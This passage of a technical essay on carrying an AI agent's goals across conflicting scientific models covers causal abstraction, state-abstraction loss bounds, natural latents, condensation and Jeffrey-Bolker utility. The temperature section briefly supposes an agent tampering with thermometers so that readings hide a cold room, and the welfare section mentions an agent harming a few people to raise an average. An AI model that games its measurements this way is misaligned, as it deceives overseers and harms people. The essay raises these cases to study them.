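$P_L^{\,i}$ is the distribution over detailed (low-level) states after intervention $i$, and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ is the distribution over simple (high-level) states after the translated intervention. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order, so that if the agent can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, it can do the same in the simple one.

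This condition is exactly what someone translating a goal would want. Let $U$ be a utility function on the simple states, and give each detailed state $x$ the utility $U(\tau(x))$. Since $\tau(x)$ has the same distribution as the simple state $y$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_L\left[U(\tau(x)) \mid i\right] = \mathbb{E}_H\left[U(y) \mid \omega(i)\right].$$

Every plan has the same expected utility in both models, so the agent's plans have the same ranking in both. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a chain of exact translations is exact, which removes the problem with the air conditioners.

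Their example of a map that fails comes from medicine. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of different diets reached contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both count as "raise total cholesterol" in the simple model, but they have opposite effects on the heart, so the model can't predict both correctly. An agent trying to prevent heart disease might rely on the simple model and choose a diet that lowers HDL.

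Averages sometimes pass the test. Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of power from the first heater adds 2 degrees to the first room and 1 degree to the second, and the second heater does the reverse. Each heater adds 3 degrees in total, so the average temperature rises by 3 degrees per unit of average power, whichever heater supplies it. A goal about the average temperature therefore carries over exactly into a model that contains only averages. If the second heater added just 1 degree to each room, the map would fail, because shifting power from the first heater to the second would lower the average temperature without changing the average power.

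#### How strict the test has to be

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the original test is too easy to pass. Their example uses two unrelated models, each with only one possible set of background conditions and no allowed intervention except doing nothing. A map that sends every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other passes the test in both directions. Their stricter definition requires that $\omega$ follow from $\tau$, that every simple state be the translation of some detailed state, and that the match hold whatever the background conditions are.

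Their energy example shows that a map's reliability still depends on what the agent can do. An object's mass, velocity and height determine its kinetic and potential energy. A model with only the two energies passes the stricter test if every intervention sets all three detailed variables at once, but fails if someone can set the mass alone. Fixing the mass still leaves every combination of energies possible, so $\omega$ translates this intervention as doing nothing. Yet doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both its energies. A goal about energy would therefore translate reliably only until the agent learned to swap the object for a heavier one. More generally, a designer can't permanently certify a map if the agent will later acquire new ways to act.

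Later work has loosened and extended the test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxes the stricter definition to allow models that match only roughly. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) covers interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it, like turning a thermostat up by two degrees. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that, with a few technical exceptions, each variable in a strong form of abstraction corresponds to its own separate group of detailed variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples. This helps with goals about patterns such as waves, because a faithful translation need not assign them parts of their own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) unifies several versions of the test and takes first steps toward relating quantum circuits to classical causal models. De Blanc's classical agent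 would need a map of that kind when it learned quantum physics.

Researchers also use the condition to look for concepts inside neural networks. They rarely find an exact match, so they measure how often the two routes agree over many interventions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cautions that passing this test is weaker evidence with some ways of aligning the two models than with others. Likewise, the more freedom designers have in choosing $\tau$, the less it means that they found one that works.

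#### Maps that agree around loops

*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) considers many models at once, such as those of neuroscientists who divide the brain into different numbers of regions. It does not assume that one true model lies behind the others, following *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025), in which agents with different causal models embed each other's knowledge in their own. For each linked pair of models, a matrix $V^\top$ translates detailed variables into simple ones, and $V$ translates them back. The network is consistent if going from a simple model to a detailed one and back always returns the starting point, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix.

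Suppose a detailed model has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a simple model has one, $y = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Translating back to the detailed model sets both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $y/\sqrt{2}$. If $y$ is 4, the detailed values are both about 2.83, and translating them gives 4 again. But if the agent starts in the detailed model with values of 3 and 1, then $y$ is about 2.83 and both values come back as 2. One round trip keeps their sum but loses their difference, so a goal about $y$ can be translated back and forth any number of times, but a goal about the difference can't be. It would therefore be safest to state a goal in the simplest model that can express it.

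D'Acunto and colleagues also work out how much the models in a consistent network can agree on. If every model is a refinement of the simplest one, they can agree on everything the simplest one describes. If two simple models summarize the same detailed model in different ways, they can agree only where their summaries overlap, which may be nowhere. The liquid drop and shell models of the nucleus look more like the second case, with the numbers of protons and neutrons in the overlap. D'Acunto and colleagues tested their method on a trading system with five agents, built from real industry-portfolio returns, and recovered the links between the agents' models with high precision. But they had constructed those models to fit together, which nobody has done for the models of the nucleus.

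### How much value can an imperfect map lose?

Few pairs of scientific models will pass an exact test, so it helps to know how much could be lost with an approximate match. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, have calculated this for Markov decision processes, models in which each state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next states. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

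*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. An agent can merge such states without losing any value. De Blanc had to compare observations instead of rewards, because his new model contains no rewards until a map supplies them.

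Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let the agent merge states that are only similar. In one version, it merges two states if, for each action, the best total reward it could go on to collect differs by at most $\varepsilon$. It then makes the best plan for the merged model and carries it out in the detailed one. Compared with the best possible plan, it loses at most

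$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is uninformative because it equals the maximum possible loss of 10.

Calculating $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing how much each action is worth in the detailed model, so a goal must already be defined in that model. Another version merges states with similar immediate rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to check, but its bound grows with the number of states. For 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00006.

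For two separate models, Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance $d$ between a state $s$ of one and a state $s'$ of the other. They begin with a pair of actions, $a$ and $a'$:

$$\delta = |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a')| + \gamma\,W$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. $W$ is the minimum total distance, weighted by the probability moved, needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since $W$ depends on $d$, a computer starts with all distances at zero and recalculates them until they converge. It computes $d$ from $\delta$ by pairing each action with its closest counterpart in the other model and taking the largest $\delta$ among these pairs.

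The best total rewards available from $s$ and $s'$ never differ by more than $d(s,s')$. The distance from one model to another is also never more than the sum of the distances through a third, which limits how errors add up along a chain of models. KL divergence lacks this property. An agent that finds the best plan in one model and carries it into another using the best available maps loses at most $2d_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between a state of the second model and its closest match in the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d_{\max} = 0.1$, that is again 2 out of 10. In tests on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, the actual loss always stayed below this bound. It even stayed below $2d_{\max}$, which is 0.2 in the example above, although Tao and colleagues have not proved that it must.

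Even with these results, a designer still has to translate the goal, because calculating $d$ requires each model to have its own rewards. The designer could use a map such as $\phi$ to supply the missing rewards, then use $d$ to check how badly a plan from one model could turn out in the other.

### Which conflicts translation can survive

The three methods cope differently with the four kinds of conflict between scientific models.

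| Kind of conflict | Fitted map between states | Exact causal abstraction | Distance between decision processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different idealizations | Survives, but may blur the goal | Usually fails, unless the designer accepts a small error | Survives, with a limit on the loss |
| Contradictory claims about what exists | Survives if the models behave alike | Survives if a suitable map exists | Survives if the models behave alike |
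| Different domains of validity | Fails, because the map has to fit every state | Survives if all interventions stay in the shared range | Fails, because one bad state can ruin the bound |
| Different predictions for the same observable | Produces a map anyway | Fails, and so reveals the conflict | Survives only if the difference is small |

All three methods compare how models behave and ignore what they contain, so contradictory ontologies are less of an obstacle than they seem. A state with a fluid surface can correspond to a state with separate orbits if the same experiments give the same results in both. As with goals about dispositions, the drawback is that a fake diamond may count as real if it responds like a real one to everything the agent can do.

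Causal abstraction has an advantage when models have different domains of validity, because the designer chooses which interventions the test must cover. A fluid model and a molecular model of water could pass the test for every intervention on flow through a wide pipe but fail it for interventions on a single grain of salt. The designer would then have to keep the agent from relying on the map between the models when the agent handles salt.

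The hardest case is when the models make different predictions, and the corridor shows why. Suppose standing at the right end is worth 1 per step, standing at the left end is worth 0.75, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The map $\phi$ translates this goal perfectly, because it matches both ends with certainty. An agent at the left end can stay there for a total of 7.50. Walking to the right end and staying there yields 8.04 according to the four-cell model but 7.31 according to the five-cell model, in which the walk takes one step longer. The agent should therefore walk if the four-cell model is right and stay if the five-cell model is right. Each end already has the same value in both models, so a more accurate translation of the goal would not help the agent decide.

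## Are there concepts that every good model must contain?

The translation methods described so far require both models. A designer who states a goal today can't apply them to a model that nobody has invented yet, so it would help to know which quantities later models must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain assumptions, later models must contain certain quantities. Only some conflicting scientific models satisfy those assumptions.

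Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment, which has at least two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the readings of two instruments. Alice explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob with a latent variable $\Lambda^B$ that may be completely different. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Trained neural networks often end up with similar internal concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee, so they ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever model he uses.

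### Mediation and redundancy

A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent of each other given its value:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

The bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about the second batch from the first, since many heads suggest a coin that favors heads. Once they know the bias, they learn nothing more about the second batch by looking at the first.

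A latent is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that it equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, a bike's color is redundant across several small patches of a photograph of the bike, because any one patch shows the color.

A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk. Because the motion of the molecules is chaotic, the chunks have almost nothing else in common.

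Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, the observables share information only through the mediator, and a redundant variable is information that they share. The exact case has a short proof. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $R$ a redundant variable, fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator, and let $p$ be the probability that $R$ equals $r$. Whenever $R$ equals $r$, both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ equal $r$. The observables are independent given $\lambda$, so the probability of both is the product of the two separate probabilities, each of which is $p$:

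$$p = P\big(f_1(X_1)=r,\ f_2(X_2)=r \mid \lambda\big) = p \cdot p$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of $R$ has probability 0 or 1 given the mediator. The mediator therefore determines $R$.

### Alice's guarantee

The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables, and that each agent's latent mediates between those observables. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

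If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines hers because his mediates. For the converse, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use a copy of $X_1$ as his latent. This copy mediates, because someone who knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about it from $X_2$. By Alice's guarantee, $X_1$ alone must then determine her latent. Bob could also have copied $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

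If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the agents can translate back and forth without loss. De Blanc's corridor maps lacked this guarantee, and each round trip blurred a goal a little more.

A designer often doesn't need a full natural latent, because the central theorem requires only that the valued quantity be redundant. The goal can refer to a coarse summary that leaves much of the data unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses such a summary. Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians almost always match unless the bias is very close to one half.

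Researchers usually measure the remaining uncertainty as an *entropy* in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem's bound for the approximate case is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The bias mediates perfectly, so the bound is $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. A model that contained the bias but no medians would therefore determine Carol's median almost completely. A direct calculation gives an even smaller uncertainty, about 0.04 bits.

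### When there is nothing to find

Not every set of observables has a natural latent. An exact one requires $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with certainty, and the observables must be independent given that shared value.

Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90 percent of days. Only a constant is perfectly redundant, meaning that either report alone determines it, but a constant doesn't explain why the stations tend to agree. An agent could use the first station's report as its latent, which would mediate perfectly, but the second station's report would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. "Regional weather" may still be a useful concept for these stations, but other modelers could explain the same reports without it.

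The answer also depends on how the agents divide the data. One roll reveals little about a die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 single rolls. If the agents instead treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, both batches give nearly the same estimate, and the bias is approximately a natural latent. The two observables can also be states of one system at different times. Over a month, information about the initial motion of a river's water is lost, but the channel keeps its shape, so the shape is roughly a natural latent between the start and the end of the month. Over a thousand years, the channel's shape is not a natural latent, for the reason Schumm and Lichty gave.

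### Filing information where it belongs

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share. Real data usually have a more complicated structure, in which some facts concern a whole region and others only one valley. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for this by giving each latent a *scope*, the set of observations that it helps to reconstruct. Suppose someone asks about a set $S$ of the observations. To answer, a system has to read every latent whose scope overlaps $S$. The *conditioned score* is the total number of bits it reads:

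$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid Y_B \text{ for all } B \supsetneq A\big) \;\ge\; H(X_S)$$

$Y_A$ is the latent with scope $A$, and $H$ is entropy. Each latent adds to the total only the entropy it has left once the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own are known. The total for any question is at least the entropy of the observations it concerns. A condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every question.

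*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. The table compares three ways of storing this information by the number of bits read to answer each question.

| Question about | Minimum | Topic filed under all three words | No topic, each word filed whole | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
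|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Only the filing system that gives the topic its correct scope always reaches the minimum. The others sometimes read the topic more than once, because some words they store whole also contain it.

A perfect condensation exists only if any single observation within a latent's scope is enough to determine the latent, as one word is enough to reveal the topic. Each latent must also depend on the others only through those above it, meaning those with wider scopes that contain its own. In any two perfect condensations of the same observations, the latent at each scope, together with all those above it, contains the same information, though the individual latents may differ. For example, one modeler might store "first animal on the list" for word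 1 and another might store "cat", but combined with the topic, both entries identify the same word. A goal should therefore refer to a latent together with everything above it.

Condensations and natural latents are closely related. Given a natural latent, a modeler can build a condensation by filing the latent under all the observations and each observation under itself. The condensation's error is the sum of the latent's mediation and redundancy errors. Conversely, collecting all of a condensation's latents that concern more than one observation gives a weak natural latent, which a modeler can still recover after dropping any one observation, though perhaps not from a single observation alone. It is an ordinary natural latent if nearly all the shared information concerns every observation. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between two condensations.

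Perfect condensations are rare, and *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) looks for weaker conditions that still produce agreement. In Eisenstat's *almost perfect* condensations, determining a latent takes several observations. For instance, if each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice, a modeler who sees each die contribute to many sums can work out its bias. When the scopes in both condensations are clearly different from one another, their latents match one to one. Without that condition, a few latents in one condensation determine each latent in the other. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* attempts to connect these conditions to the conditioned score, a problem Eisenstat had left open.

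Eisenstat expects the looser kind of match in a random walk, where a particle moves one step left or right at random. Two modelers can each summarize its path by recording its position at a few times, then at times between those, and so on. If they choose different times, their records won't match individually, but a few of one modeler's records are enough to estimate any of the other's fairly well. A goal about one modeler's record would then become a goal about several of the other's. Eisenstat wants to extend this to models of magnets near their critical temperature, where physicists use coarse-grained variables much like these latents. His dice example is rather artificial, as he admits.

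Kirchner made a first attempt to compute the score. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, a sparse autoencoder (a common tool for extracting concepts from neural networks) achieved 86 percent of the best possible saving. When the shared concept was instead a choice among 50 words, a much older statistical method did better, because the autoencoder split the choice into separate concepts such as "word 1 is gym". Kirchner has not tested whether two good condensations of real data agree, which is what matters most for a goal.

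### Which conflicts the theorems cover

Under the translatability theorem, two models can contradict each other completely about what exists. Valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory, for example, disagree about bonds but not about energies. If each theory explains everything that two measurements of a molecule have in common, each must contain a counterpart to any quantity that both measurements reveal. This also helps to explain the trouble with propellane. In an ordinary diamond, the ridge of electron density and the build-up of electrons show the same bonds, so "bonded" is redundant across the two tests. Between propellane's central atoms, the two tests give different results, so "bonded" is not redundant there.

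The theorem can also apply to models with different domains of validity, because Alice and Bob only need to agree about the observables in the theorem. A designer can therefore include the water in the pipe and exclude the grain of salt, as with causal abstraction.

The agents do have to agree about which observables there are and how to divide them, and this can be difficult. In the gas example, the observables are the detailed states of chunks of gas, which are defined within a particular physical theory. An agent that believed in classical atoms would describe those states differently from one that believed in quantum fields, so they would not share the observables that the theorem requires. Instrument readings are a safer choice. Condensation makes a similar assumption about its "given variables". Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that the agents need to agree only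 that these variables exist, not on every question about them.

Dividing data poorly can hide the concepts in it. When Kirchner took random 12-token windows from the open web (a token is a word or part of one), no method found shared concepts worth recording. The text still had topics, but no topic was tied to a particular position in the window, such as the fourth. If one ecologist divided a forest by area and another divided it by species, they might have the same trouble finding each other's latents.

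Mediation is also a strong assumption, because Bob's model has to explain everything the observables have in common. Scientists often simplify a model by leaving some correlations unexplained, and any that Bob leaves out add to the theorem's error.

The theorem excludes models outright if their predictions conflict. The liquid drop and shell models, for example, give different predictions of how tightly lead-209 holds its last neutron. Such models assign different probabilities to the same observable, so a latent in one is not guaranteed to be a function of the latents in the other.

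### A small disagreement with large effects

*Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*, an article from 2024, shows by example that models with almost the same predictions need not have almost the same natural latents. A communication line takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and outputs a million bits, $X_2$. Either the line works and the output equals the input, or it is broken and the output is random and independent of the input. Agent $P$ is nearly certain that the line works and agent $Q$ is nearly certain that it is broken, but each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of $1/2^{50}$.

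The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either agent of the other's view. But for $P$ the whole input is an excellent natural latent, since the output reveals it, while for $Q$ the best natural latent is empty. Each latent is accurate to within a billionth of a bit for its own agent, but the two latents differ by a million bits. A goal stated in terms of what input and output have in common would therefore refer to a great deal in $P$'s model and almost nothing in $Q$'s.

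One repair is to choose the natural latent by *resampling*. The agent redraws each observable from its distribution given the others, and uses the new values as the latent. If the agents' original predictions differ by $D$ bits and there are $n$ observables, their resampled latents given the same data differ by at most $nD$ bits, averaged over the first agent's predictions. For the communication line, that is at most $2 \times 50 = 100$ bits, far below a million. The bound weakens as the number of observables grows, though a designer could use only a few at a time.

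Another response is that the agents can settle their disagreement by experiment. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents, but notes that such agents make different predictions and could in principle test them. This is easy for the communication line. If the first 100 bits of output match the input, $Q$ should change its mind, since a broken line would produce such a match with probability only $1/2^{100}$. This reply works when one model will replace another, but it doesn't help much with the nucleus, where physicists did the experiment long ago and still use the liquid drop model.

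Some readers of the 2024 article doubted that the counterexample was a problem, because a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts. For example, a short paper reporting a clever experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. One reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis, rather than look for a single latent that covers both. It would also assign each hypothesis a probability and make plans that work whichever is right. That seems closer to what scientists do with inconsistent models, but it leaves the agent with two versions of its goal.

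*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a version of the theory without probability distributions. It defines natural latents in terms of the shortest programs that reproduce the data, using the same preference for short programs as AIXI. In this version, a difference between two agents' starting assumptions is only added to the error, so 50 bits of disagreement can't become a million bits of error. But nobody can compute the shortest programs in general, and the article doesn't prove that such latents exist in any interesting case.

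*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a more practical result, for an agent that takes a weighted average of several models' predictions. If a latent is approximately natural for this average, and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model. One reader illustrates this with models of share prices, where "market conditions" is the candidate latent. If one of the models generated prices at random, the latent would stop being approximately natural when that model's weight went up. A designer could apply this test to models that make different predictions, which the translatability theorem doesn't cover. Passing it would show that the latent belongs in all the models, though they could still disagree about its value or about how an action would change it.

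### Temperature, welfare and biodiversity

Temperature is about the best case for a goal built on shared latents. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses it to explain how social scientists model measurement. Two thermometer readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, depend on an unobserved temperature $\tau$:

$$x_i = w_i\,\tau + \epsilon_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the sensitivity of thermometer $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is its error. Because the errors are independent, $\tau$ mediates between the readings. If the errors are also small, each reading nearly determines $\tau$, so $\tau$ is approximately a natural latent.

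A designer could therefore define a room's temperature as whatever variable makes the readings of several thermometers independent and can be recovered from each of them. The utility function could again subtract 3 points for each degree away from 20°C. The definition doesn't mention atoms, so the agent could keep it after adopting a quantum model. It would look for a function of its new latents that satisfies the definition. The theorem guarantees that one exists if the new model makes the same predictions and accounts for the agreement between the thermometers.

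The precision of the translation depends on the instruments. Suppose the goal depends on the temperature only to the nearest degree, and each thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees. One reading then leaves an average of about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the rounded temperature, nearly all of it from temperatures near the midpoint between two whole degrees. The new model must determine the rounded temperature with at most twice that uncertainty, or about half a bit. Thermometers ten times more accurate reduce this limit to about 0.05 bits.

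The definition also shows when the concept stops applying. If someone opens a window in winter, the readings at the two ends of the room no longer agree, and there is no single temperature for the goal to refer to. The agent could cause the same problem by heating one thermometer. If it heated all of them equally, they would still agree, and no one could tell from the readings alone that the room was cold. Using instruments that work in different ways would make such tampering harder, but a latent is natural only for a particular probability distribution, and a capable agent can change that distribution by acting.

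The things people value may not be natural latents. One reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that natural latents don't seem to single out what matters. The reply was that latents spread over more of the world are more likely to matter to any given agent. For example, what all cats have in common is relevant in more places than one cat's genome, except to an agent that spends a lot of time near that cat. A later commenter countered that the features cats share are not what matters most about them, and that cats' combined effect on the ecosystem may matter more. A review of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* makes the related point that useful categories depend partly on an agent's preferences. In the article's example, a customer and a bartender look at the same drinks, but the customer sorts them by color and the bartender by alcohol content, so they could easily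 end up with the wrong order.

Welfare is likely to fail in several ways. A designer might use a person's own reports and choices as the observables. These often disagree, and what best explains their agreement may be mood or wealth, neither of which is what most people mean by welfare. Someone who hides a serious illness might show no sign of it in either observable. Across a whole population, nobody can recover one person's suffering by looking at other people. The average of a large random sample is close to the average of everyone else, so average welfare is roughly redundant. But an agent that pursued only the average could make a few people miserable for a small gain to the rest.

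Biodiversity is a more direct problem, because much of its value lies in the differences between places. Suppose one half of a forest has 60 species and the other half has 50, with 30 of them in both. The forest then has 80 species, but neither half alone is enough to determine that number. The halves share a climate and the 30 widespread species. An agent whose goal was based only on those shared features would have no reason to protect the other 50 species. The designer could avoid this by defining the goal as the number of different species in the two halves combined, which any model that includes both species lists can calculate. The models would then have to agree about which organisms belong to the same species.

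## Can a goal be stated without a lowest level of description?

People who want to protect a forest's species don't need to know what trees ultimately consist of. But a standard utility function takes a complete description of the world as input, so the designer has to define "species" in terms of whatever that description contains at its lowest level. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) calls this view of utility *reductive utility* and argues that an agent can be perfectly rational without it.

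### The case against reductive utility

Reductive utility combines three assumptions. A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, which fixes every fact about its basic ingredients, such as where each particle is. Utility is a function of worlds, so physically identical worlds have the same utility. The function is also *computable*, meaning a program can read the description of a world, calculate its utility to any desired accuracy, and stop.

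AIXI-atomic defines goals in terms of raw physics. A goal about beauty or consciousness would require a detector for that property that worked on raw physics, and a new theory of physics could then cause an ontological crisis.

Demski's main objection is to the requirement that goals be computable. A program that stops has read only a finite part of the world's description, so the rest can't matter much. This excludes some goals that look simple. In his example, an agent gains 10 points if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. Its history is a string of digits, with a 1 for the day it presses the button. A program can search the string for a 1, but if there are only zeros, it will search forever and never output −10.

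The agent can still estimate how well it is doing. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is $1/(1+2^n)$. Its expected utility falls from 0 at the start to −3.3 after one day and −9.98 after ten. Each estimate takes a moment to calculate, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. (An agent with this goal would simply press the button at once, which guarantees 10 points.)

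Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone needs such goals. She also gives a case where the estimates are impossible to compute. Suppose a machine picks a program at random and presses the button on day $n$ if the program stops after exactly $n$ steps. The probability of a press on a given day is computable. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, and computer scientists have proved that no program can compute it.

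### Values attached to events

Demski's alternative starts from a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Its basic objects are *events*, things the agent can consider true or false, such as "a diamond is here" or "I will press the button". The events form a *Boolean algebra*, which means the agent can combine any two of them with "and" or "or" and negate any of them. Every event except the impossible one has a probability $P$ and a desirability $U$, which is how good the agent expects things to be if the event occurs.

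The theory does not assume that complete worlds exist. Bolker's algebra is *atomless*, so the agent can always divide an event into more specific ones and never reaches a description that settles every question. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience.

The main constraint is the averaging axiom. For incompatible events $X$ and $Y$,

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

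Someone who prefers one museum to another should therefore rank "one or the other" between the two.

This suits an agent whose theory of physics may change. The agent can value the event "a diamond is here" before it knows about nuclei, and discovering isotopes later only divides that event into finer ones. For simplicity, suppose that every diamond consists entirely of carbon-12 or entirely of carbon-13, which has one more neutron. A diamond is worth 10 and no diamond is worth 0. The probability that a diamond is carbon-12 is 0.99, and the probability that it is carbon-13 is 0.01. The table shows three ways to divide the value.

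| Value of a carbon-12 diamond | Value of a carbon-13 diamond | Value of "a diamond is here" at 99 to 1 | Value if the two kinds become equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 20 | −980 | 10 | −480 |

All three sets of values satisfy the axiom. Most people would choose the first, since they never cared about neutrons. An agent with the second would rather have a 2 percent chance of a carbon-12 diamond than a carbon-13 diamond for certain, and an agent with the third would go to great lengths to avoid carbon-13. The three agents agree about diamonds in general only while carbon-13 is rare, and an agent that manufactures diamonds might itself make carbon-13 common. Coherence therefore lets an agent keep its goal when it discovers isotopes, but it doesn't determine what the goal implies about them.

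*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to agents that expect to draw distinctions they have not yet thought of. Its *refinement reflection principle* requires the present value of an option to equal the value that the agent expects to give it after more careful thought. This principle also fixes only an average, so an agent that values diamonds at 10 might think it is equally likely to end up valuing both kinds at 12 or both at 8.

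They prove that an agent should expect to gain by refining its best option if it can choose among the refined versions and thinks they might differ in value. For example, if the agent considers the first two rows of the table equally likely, it expects to get a diamond worth 10 or 10.1, an average of 10.05. But the agent measures this gain by the values it settles on. If the designer wanted the first row and the agent arrives at the second, the agent will count that as an improvement even though the designer won't.

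### Savage or Jeffrey and Bolker?

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which remains foundational in economics, separates states of the world from the consequences that the agent cares about. An act is any function that assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent has to rank every act. With only ten states and five consequences, there are $5^{10}$ acts, or nearly 10 million. Many make no sense, such as an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

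In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) compare how well Savage's theory and the Jeffrey-Bolker theory suit an agent that is part of the world. They want a theory to have *richness*, which means including everything the agent can meaningfully consider, even claims about itself, and *austerity*, which means excluding whatever the agent thinks is impossible. Savage's theory lacks richness because the agent assigns no probabilities to its own acts, and it lacks austerity because it includes absurd acts that the agent thinks are impossible. They argue that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory has both properties.

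One reader replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if "state" and "act" are interpreted flexibly enough, and asked whether Jeffrey and Bolker demand more from an agent than a simple ranking of acts. An older objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* attributes to Isaac Levi, is that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended these probabilities as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

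Incomplete preferences and imprecise probabilities are relevant to conflicting models. Standard decision theory requires complete preferences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. A designer could therefore specify the values of a few events and leave the rest open. But if one model ranks plan A above plan B and another ranks B above A, a goal that includes both rankings contains a contradiction, and filling gaps won't remove it.

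Herrmann and colleagues also pointed out that an agent's preferences need not determine a single probability function. Suppose $X$ and its negation each have a probability of 0.5, and their values are 1 and −1. The agent can replace $P$ with $P(1 + U/2)$ and $U$ with $U/(1 + U/2)$ for every event, as long as every original value is above −2. The probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the values become 0.67 and −2, but the ranking of events stays the same. This could reconcile two models with different probabilities only if the designer's values also differed between them in exactly the way that preserves the ranking. If the values stay the same, the rankings can still conflict.

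### What inconsistent models lack

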